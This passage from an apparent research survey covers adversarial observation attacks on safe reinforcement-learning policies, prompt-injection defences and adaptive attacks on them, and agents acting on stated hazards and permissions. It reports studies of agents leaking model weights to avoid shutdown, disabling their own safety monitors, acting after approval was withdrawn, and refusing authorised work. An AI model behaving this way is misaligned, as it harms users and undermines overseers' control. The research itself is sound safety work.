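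| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20.0 | 310 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 80.6 | 122 | 9.0 |

The adversary raised the cost in all six tasks and the reward in four. It failed to raise the reward in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, so an operator could have noticed that something was wrong in those two tasks.

Adversarial training reduced the cost under false readings in every task, but it also lowered the reward under true readings, by 10% in Car-Run and 56% in Drone-Circle. Training with random errors did not give the same protection. In Car-Run, the cost under the reward-raising perturbations was still 183.9, almost the same as for the standard policy.

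### How long the protection lasts

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from falsifying a single observation:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε · (pC + γC / (1 − γ))

Here p is the highest probability, under any action, of entering an unsafe state on the next step, C is the largest possible cost of a step, and γ is the discount factor. L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes when its observation changes, and therefore how much the policy relies on what it observes. Falsifying a reading can't harm a policy that ignores it, but the reading can't help that policy either. A policy that behaves very differently at distances of one and two has a large L.

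This suggests another defence, regularisation, which penalises the policy during training if small changes in its observation alter its actions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it generally protected policies less well than adversarial training did. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, when they retested the policies that Liu's group had released. Their attacker had only recordings of safe behaviour and no access to the policies' internal workings. The table gives the average cost per episode.

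| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, reward-raising | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Best regularised version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training helped somewhat in Car-Circle and made matters worse in Drone-Run. The best regularised policy was far safer, but regularisation could lower the reward under true readings, as in Drone-Run, where it was 553 compared with 1,137 for the standard policy. The retest used one trained policy per entry and an ε of 0.10, whereas Liu and colleagues trained with 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones. It therefore shows only that the protection may not extend to errors larger than those used in training.

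Fan and colleagues also tested policies that kept away from their limit. These policies, trained with a different algorithm, drove more slowly in Car-Run and incurred no cost at an ε of 0.10 or below. This fits the argument that unused budget protects a policy.

Protection can also fail when errors of the same general kind follow a different pattern over time. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training against perturbations that build up from step to step, and compared it with a new method designed for them. Each entry gives two average costs, the first under the separate, cost-raising perturbations that adversarial training had prepared for and the second under the ones that build up.

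| Task | Adversarial training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 → 25.32 | 15.56 → 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 → 29.32 | 6.62 → 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 → 2.80 | 7.58 → 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.72 → 0.18 |

In all four tasks, the new method had a lower average cost than the other defence when perturbations built up and a higher one when they did not. Each defence worked best against the errors it was designed for, although many of the spreads are wide.

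A designer can instead check a trained policy against every error up to a given size. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) calculates the set of actions a policy might take if its observation were wrong by any amount within a bound. It reports the proportion of tested states in which all of these actions meet the safety margins. This measure can rank policies differently from average cost, so a low average cost does not show that a policy tolerates bad readings.

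### Random errors and chosen ones

In Fan and colleagues' test on a physical robot, deliberately chosen errors did much more harm than random ones. The robot drove around an indoor track using numbers that a network had extracted from its camera image, along with its measured speed and turning rate. With errors limited to an ε of 0.1, chosen errors sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random errors never did so in five runs. In simulation, however, random errors at the same ε raised the average cost in Drone-Run from 0 to 128.8.

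Raman and colleagues prove that even near-perfect concept predictors offer no protection in the worst case. Their bound on the reward lost to a concept bottleneck depends on e, the largest difference in action values between two states that have the same concept values. If every predictor makes some errors, an adversary who chooses the states where they occur, limited only by each predictor's overall error rate, can raise e to the largest difference between any two states in the environment. With no concepts at all, e would be just as large, so the bound no longer guarantees any benefit from them.

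The adversary needs very few errors to do this. It picks the two states whose action values differ most, then changes the concepts in one to match the other. In a world of 10,000 states, this takes at most one error per concept, so each predictor could still be 99.99% accurate. On the island, the adversary might make a cell on the shore look like one far inland.

Suppose instead that each predictor is right with probability q and makes its errors at random and independently. If two states differ in a concept, their predicted values for it still differ with probability

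q² + (1 − q)²

because the difference survives when both predictions are right or both are wrong. At 95% accuracy, this is 90.5%. The predictions therefore hide a difference in one concept 9.5% of the time, differences in two concepts at once 0.9% of the time, and differences in three less than 0.1% of the time. Extra concepts protect a policy well against random errors, but not against an adversary who can falsify all of them in the same state.

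The lemma concerns a guarantee rather than the average score. A policy that confuses two rarely visited states may lose almost no reward, but the confusion is still dangerous if one of those states is the edge of the water. Ordinary inaccuracy can also lower the average score. In Raman and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the policy reached only 43 out of 100 with concept predictors at 85% accuracy, and 77 with three concepts at 95% accuracy. In Pong, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal play, although Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents had learned well from object positions with random errors.

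### Telling the policy how far to trust its inputs

If a reading may be wrong, the designer can tell the policy how uncertain it is. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested this with a simulated car that had to drive 150 metres down a straight road behind slower traffic. The car received an overhead map of nearby vehicles, and the researchers sometimes deleted one or more vehicles from it. Agents with an input describing the current fault adapted to the situation and generally finished faster, while still accounting for the risk, than agents without this information, which drove defensively throughout.

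That input was always correct and specified which vehicles were missing, such as the one directly ahead, so it was closer to a correction than to a measure of uncertainty. A real perception system would have less information about its own mistakes.

Uncertainty can also enter the policy through its existing inputs. In *Robust RL Navigation Via Sensitivity-Aware Observation Augmentation*, Zhu, Simeon and Cognetti (2025) took a trained policy for flying through a gate and used a model to predict how far errors in the robot's estimated state could push it towards an obstacle. They then adjusted the obstacle reading to allow for the worst predicted deviation. The policy needed no retraining or additional inputs.

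| Outcome in 100 trials | Original policy | With uncertainty margin |
|---|---|---|
| Passed through the gate | 21 | 14 |
| Did not pass, no collision | 60 | 75 |
| Collided | 19 | 11 |

Collisions fell by eight, but successful passes fell by seven. The robot became more cautious, like the island robot that subtracts one from every reading. With only 100 trials each, chance could also explain the difference in collisions.

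Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang (2026), in *DOBB*, point out that a policy given its uncertainty still has to learn how much distance that uncertainty requires, and what it learns may hold only for the conditions it trained in. Their method calculates the distance instead. It draws a rectangle around each robot that covers the uncertainty in the robot's position, its expected movement before the next decision, and the space it needs to stop. The policy receives the size of its own rectangle and the gaps between rectangles.

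Across four environments, this method had the lowest average failure rate of those tested, 2.6%. Collision failures stayed at or below 2.3% when the researchers changed the robots' handling or the uncertainty in their positions beyond what training had covered. The method also used a new reward based on the rectangles, so the result does not isolate the effect of the inputs. It is consistent with the braking example, in which supplying a stopping distance worked on new floors but supplying friction did not.

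A calculated margin still depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. The rectangle extends beyond the robot's body by about 2.24 standard deviations of the position error, or 45 centimetres if the standard deviation is 20 centimetres. If the standard deviation is wrongly estimated at 10 centimetres, the margin shrinks to 22 centimetres. With normally distributed errors, the true position then falls outside the margin about 26% of the time along each axis (forwards–backwards or sideways), instead of 2.5%.

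Uncertainty estimates can do more than make a robot keep further away from everything. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot's policy a map of where nearby people might move. The robot navigated better when the predicted areas grew with the uncertainty of each person's motion than when the map enlarged every area by a large fixed amount.

A policy may also be able to infer the margin. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trained a camera-only safety filter to copy a teacher that knew a nearby person's estimated velocity and the uncertainty of that estimate. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's extra caution from past images alone, and it avoided collisions in 86.1% of runs, compared with 91.5% for the teacher. If the teacher ignored the uncertainty, it trusted an outdated velocity after the person had left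 its view, and the student copied that mistake.

### Labels for the source of a text

For a language model agent, the corresponding variable is the label that marks each passage as coming from the user or from outside. The label is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which a stranger plants an instruction in an e-mail or other text that the agent reads. The software that fetches the e-mail can record its source and pass the label to the model separately from the text, so the stranger does not control the label. The main risk is therefore that the model follows the planted instruction even though the label is correct.

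*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built such labels into the model's input. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. The method adds a second, learned list that depends on whether the token belongs to the developer's instructions, the user's request or outside data. This improved the average rate of correct behaviour under attack by up to about 16 percentage points on one benchmark and about 19 on another.

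*ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) instead applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token of outside data, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in an e-mail from the first layer onwards. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and resisted prompt injection better, even without training aimed specifically at safety.

Such gains on fixed benchmarks may not last once attackers adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, tailoring their attempts to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 12 included methods that mark or separate outside text, but not the two designs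 that change how the model represents it. Those two may hold up better against adaptive attacks, but their benchmark gains do not establish this.

In the safe reinforcement learning experiments, too, training against one kind of false reading gave much less protection against another. Source labels, however, can remain accurate during an attack. Software outside the model can then use them to refuse, for example, any payment that originates in an e-mail, whether or not the model has been persuaded to make it. The shield that Carr and colleagues tested had the same advantage over merely listing the safe actions for the agent. To enforce rules based on source labels, the software must trace which text led to each action, which is difficult once the model has combined several sources into one plan.

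## Whether language model agents act on the safety information they are given

A language model can follow an instruction that a stranger planted even when a label correctly identifies the instruction's source. An agent can likewise fail to act on any hazard or permission that a designer states in its context, the text it receives before it acts. To act safely on a fact, the agent must have it, recognise that it applies, and change its action accordingly. A failure at any of these steps can lead to the same accident, so counting accidents does not show which step to fix.

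*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly separates what an agent believes about its surroundings, which outcomes it prefers, and how it turns the two into an action. It reports a gap between belief and action in a gridworld described in text, where the researchers know the best move in every state.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested the three steps on the same cases. They used ToolEmu, an environment in which one language model simulates the software tools that another model uses, and collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. In one, the user's disk was nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. The researchers made three tests from each run:

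- knowledge: the model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky
- identification: the model reads the full record of the run and answers the same question
- execution: the model takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do next

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
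| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

Most failures occur when an agent recognises a risk but does not avoid it. GPT-4 recognised the fewest risks of the nine models but had the second-best execution score. The gap between recognising risks and execution was no smaller for more capable models, or for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

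The design exaggerates the gap somewhat. The right answer in the first two tests is always "yes", so a model that called everything risky would score 100%. The summaries in the knowledge test also make the risk easier to recognise, because they pick out the detail that matters, such as the missing check on the files. The execution test uses only situations in which some agent had already acted unsafely, so the 13% does not measure how often agents behave safely in ordinary use.

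These models are old, but newer competent agents still behave unsafely. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on websites, phones and simulated robots, and the best agent completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. The study did not vary what the agents were told, so its results cannot show where the failure occurs.

An agent can also lose a fact it once had. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer.

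### Reminders and checks

Tang and colleagues tried adding written safety guidelines to the agent's prompt, and they also tried a verifier, a second copy of the same model that checked each proposed action before the agent carried it out. If the verifier found a risk, it sent back a critique and the agent proposed something else. Another copy first summarised the run for the verifier. In a case about sharing financial data, the verifier flagged the range of dates when it had no summary, but with a summary it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

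| Model | No remedy | Guidelines | Verifier with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Average of all eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

The figures are pass rates on the execution test. The paper reports that the verifier reduced risky actions by 55.3%, but based on the averages, this is a drop in percentage points. The share of runs that failed the test fell from 86% to 31%, a relative drop of almost two thirds.

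Neither the guidelines nor the verifier gave the agent new facts about its situation. The guidelines mostly reminded it of risks it could already name, yet they produced more than half the improvement that the verifier did. DeepSeek-R1 improved nearly as much with the guidelines as with the verifier, whereas GPT-4o-mini improved much more with the verifier.

The verifier had the same knowledge as the agent and read the same record, so its advantage came from judging each proposed action separately, before the agent took it. Models are better at judging an action than at choosing one, and the verifier uses that judgement to block actions that fail. It also gives the agent a critique explaining what was wrong. Tang and colleagues did not test a verifier that only blocked actions or one that only commented on them, so their results do not show how much blocking and commenting each contributed.

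Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.72 with no remedy to 1.17 with the guidelines and 1.18 with the verifier, so the safer agents were not simply doing less.

### Turning warnings into written rules

An agent may also have to discover what is dangerous. In his study of danger warnings, Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agents one bit of safety information per step, which indicated whether the action had been dangerous but not why. Each agent had three rounds of three episodes.

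An agent began with one rule, to navigate to the target efficiently. In each episode it wrote a complete plan of moves, which the software then ran. After three episodes, the same model read the plans, the rewards and any warnings, such as that step 3 had been dangerous. It then looked for what the dangerous episodes had in common and rewrote the rules, up to a maximum of ten. Only the rules carried over to the next round, because the model's weights stayed fixed and it had no memory of earlier calls.

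One environment was the Absent Supervisor gridworld. Warnings were based on the hidden performance score rather than the reward, so taking the shortcut across the penalised tile triggered one even when no supervisor was present. In one series, Claude's first three plans all crossed the tile, for a performance of 17. Claude then wrote that the tile was hazardous regardless of other conditions, and later added that no reward justified stepping on it. Its performance rose to 41, the best possible. This rule does not mention the supervisor, so an agent can follow it without knowing whether one is present.

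Gallego reports 41 for both models with warnings and 17 for agents with a fixed prompt in his text, but the results in his table are less clear-cut. The table shows the median performance in the last round over three series, with the range in brackets.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rules rewritten with warnings | 25 (17–41) | 41 (41–41) |
| Rules rewritten from reward alone | 17 (17–17) | 41 (17–41) |
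| Fixed prompt | 17 (17–17) | 17 (17–17) |

Claude reached 41 in only some of its series, and Gemini usually reached it without warnings. Tasks with irreversible actions give clearer evidence. In one, the agent had to update a database and could overwrite its whole structure in a single step. This step was described as faster, with no mention that it destroyed data. With warnings, both models avoided it in every final-round episode and had a median score of 46. Without warnings, both kept using it and had median scores of 37 or 38.

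After every episode, the agents that learned from reward alone received feedback that there had been no safety warnings, even if they had just done something dangerous. The comparison is therefore partly between true warnings and false reassurance. Agents with a fixed prompt received no such message and still overwrote the database, but they had no chance to learn.

The warning arrives only after the whole plan has run, so a real agent would learn that overwriting the database was dangerous only after losing the data. The method also depends on the warnings being reliable. When one safe step in five set off a false warning, performance in Absent Supervisor fell back to 17, although two of the five gridworlds were unaffected even when half of all safe steps set off false warnings.

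### A conflict stated, inferred or discovered

In the results so far, more safety information has meant safer behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) report what looks like the opposite in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, in 94 simulated mailboxes of eight messages each, where it could keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. In one, the agent's goal was to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes. It could do this by sending the company's private model weights to an outside panel, but one message said that no outsider was authorised to receive them.

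The researchers presented each conflict in three ways:

- stated: all eight messages were open, and a note named the harmful action as "the only available way to preserve the assigned objective"
- inferred: the same messages were open, without the note
- discovered: the messages were closed, and the agent had to find and read them

Each version had 1,880 runs. A language model labelled every run by its final outcome.

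| Version | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither | Harmful share of resolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 59.0% |
| Inferred | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Discovered | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% | 17.6% |

A resolved run is one that ends in either the harmful action or a refusal. The overall rate of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(resolved) × P(harm | resolved)

For the stated version this is 0.768 × 0.590 = 0.453, and for the discovered version it is 0.158 × 0.176 = 0.028.

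The first fall, from 45.3% to 25.4%, came from removing only the note, which told the agent how to reach its goal and that nothing else would work. Removing it took away a reason to do harm. Both versions contained the messages that made the action harmful, so the fall does not show that agents are safer when they know less about hazards.

The second fall, to 2.8%, came mainly from runs that never reached a decision. Refusals also fell, from 33.1% to 13.0%. The harmful action required identifiers that appeared only in the messages, so an agent that failed to read the messages could not carry it out. A more thorough agent would find both the identifiers and the reasons not to take the action.

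The harmful share of resolved runs also fell, from 43.4% to 17.6%, and unresolved runs do not directly explain that fall. But few runs in the discovered version were resolved, and 25 of the 94 conflicts had no resolved runs. The fall holds for these particular conflicts, but when Jaipersaud and Creager allowed for a different choice of goals and harms, their results were also consistent with no fall. A human agreed with the model's label in 25 of 30 sampled runs, but in only six of the ten from the inferred version, which adds some uncertainty.

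These results all come from one model, whose prompt stated that its mailbox was fictional. This disclosure cannot explain the differences between the versions, but evaluation awareness may have affected all three rates.

### When the wording makes the harm plain

Jaipersaud and Creager also put the facts of each conflict into a single prompt and varied how the model had to answer. The model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of answers when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

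In the conflict over the model weights, the model's answers differed sharply between formats. When it had to pick one of two lettered options, the probability of the harmful one was below 0.1%. When it wrote a sentence or issued a command, it sent the weights in all ten answers for each format. All three prompts included the statement that no outsider was authorised to receive the weights, but only the lettered question also included a description of the action itself as a transfer to an unauthorised party. That description may have helped the model recognise that sending the weights was unauthorised, which it otherwise failed to do.

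Once the model had answered such a question, it usually acted in line with its answer. In a separate test with short prompts, the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation and then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful answer and about 3% of the time after a refusal. Asking the model for an explicit judgement just before it acts may therefore affect its behaviour more than leaving the same fact in the context, which is consistent with the verifier's success.

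### Stated stakes and actions that can be undone

The severity of a stated harm also influenced the model's choice. In short prompts that combined 14 goals with 18 harms, Jaipersaud and Creager measured D, the log-odds that the model would choose the harm over losing the goal. Separately, they had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. They then fitted

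D ≈ α + β_G · G − β_H · H

where α, β_G and β_H are constants. This simple rule explained 56% of the variation among conflicts that they had left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. Stating a more serious harm made the model more likely to refuse, but stating a more important goal pushed it the other way. A warning about severity may therefore fail if the same prompt makes the task sound vital.

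Some agents also respond to whether an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results, then repeated part of the test on 13 of them, replacing the irreversible action with a reversible one. With the reversible action, four agents acted more often in one version of the test, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did in another, by 29 to 38 points. Most of the 13 showed no such increase, although caution about irreversible actions is sensible.

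In the same work, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes cancelled a record when another record also matched the request. In one version of the test, its final message mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but by then the cancellation had gone through.

### Stated permissions

Permissions are harder to infer than most hazards, because two people can make the same request when only one is authorized to make it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses the term authorization alignment for an agent's tendency to stay within the limits its user set in ordinary language, when no software enforces them and nobody is trying to trick it. Agents can easily misread such limits. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety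 monitors* (2026), the company did not know whether the agents had followed ordinary instructions too zealously or were evading oversight.

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating permissions formally helps. They first examined four open-source systems that connect language models to chat programs and tools. None told the model what its user was allowed to do.

The researchers then wrote 135 pairs of tasks set in a fictional consulting firm. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry out one and refuse the other because the user's permissions or a document's source differ. If the prompt leaves out this difference, the two tasks are identical to the model, so no policy can reliably get both right. The table gives averages for ten models.

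| What the system provides | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor permissions | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Source and permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus a check that blocks every unauthorised action | 100% | 63% | 63% |

The models refused far more unauthorised requests while completing as many authorised ones as before. This is strong evidence that they used the stated permissions rather than becoming more cautious in general. The prompt also explained what the new fields meant and told the model to refuse anything outside them, so the improvement came from the information in the fields and the instruction together.

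The models still failed more than a third of the requests that they had permission to carry out. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the material, such as personnel data, and did not mention permissions. In another 12%, the model claimed that some authorisation was missing when nothing in the prompt indicated this. Giving models the list of permissions alongside the source reduced refusals over sensitivity but increased unsupported claims of missing authorisation, because some models misread the list.

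Models varied widely around the average. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. A software check that blocks unauthorised actions would help Grok a great deal but the other four hardly at all, because they already refuse nearly all unauthorised requests and the check cannot make them complete authorised ones.

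### Permission that changes during a task

A permission can also expire between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it acts. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave agents tasks that required preparing a change and then applying it. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each entry shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change.

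| Model | No signal | Notice | Could ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

The two stronger models acted on a notice almost every time, a far better record than the older agents had in the execution test. When the models had to request the same fact, only GPT-5.6 Sol did well, because it nearly always asked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly could act on the information, but it did not look for it in two thirds of the runs.

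Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because the model issued the final command together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive.

An agent cannot act on information that arrives after its last decision. Santos-Grueiro shows this with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, which can pause a command until a person approves it. When the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain carried out the approved command without giving the model another turn. All 28 such commands ran without valid authority. In matching runs, a check at the moment of execution stopped all 28.

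Agents sometimes used information to finish a task that the check alone could not. In a coding test, agents had to publish a software fix after the owner had silently withdrawn permission to release it to customers. With a check in place, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no unauthorised releases in 12 runs. In 11 of them, the agent then published the fix to a separate test server, as its instructions permitted. None of these agents had asked whether the permission still held before first trying to publish.
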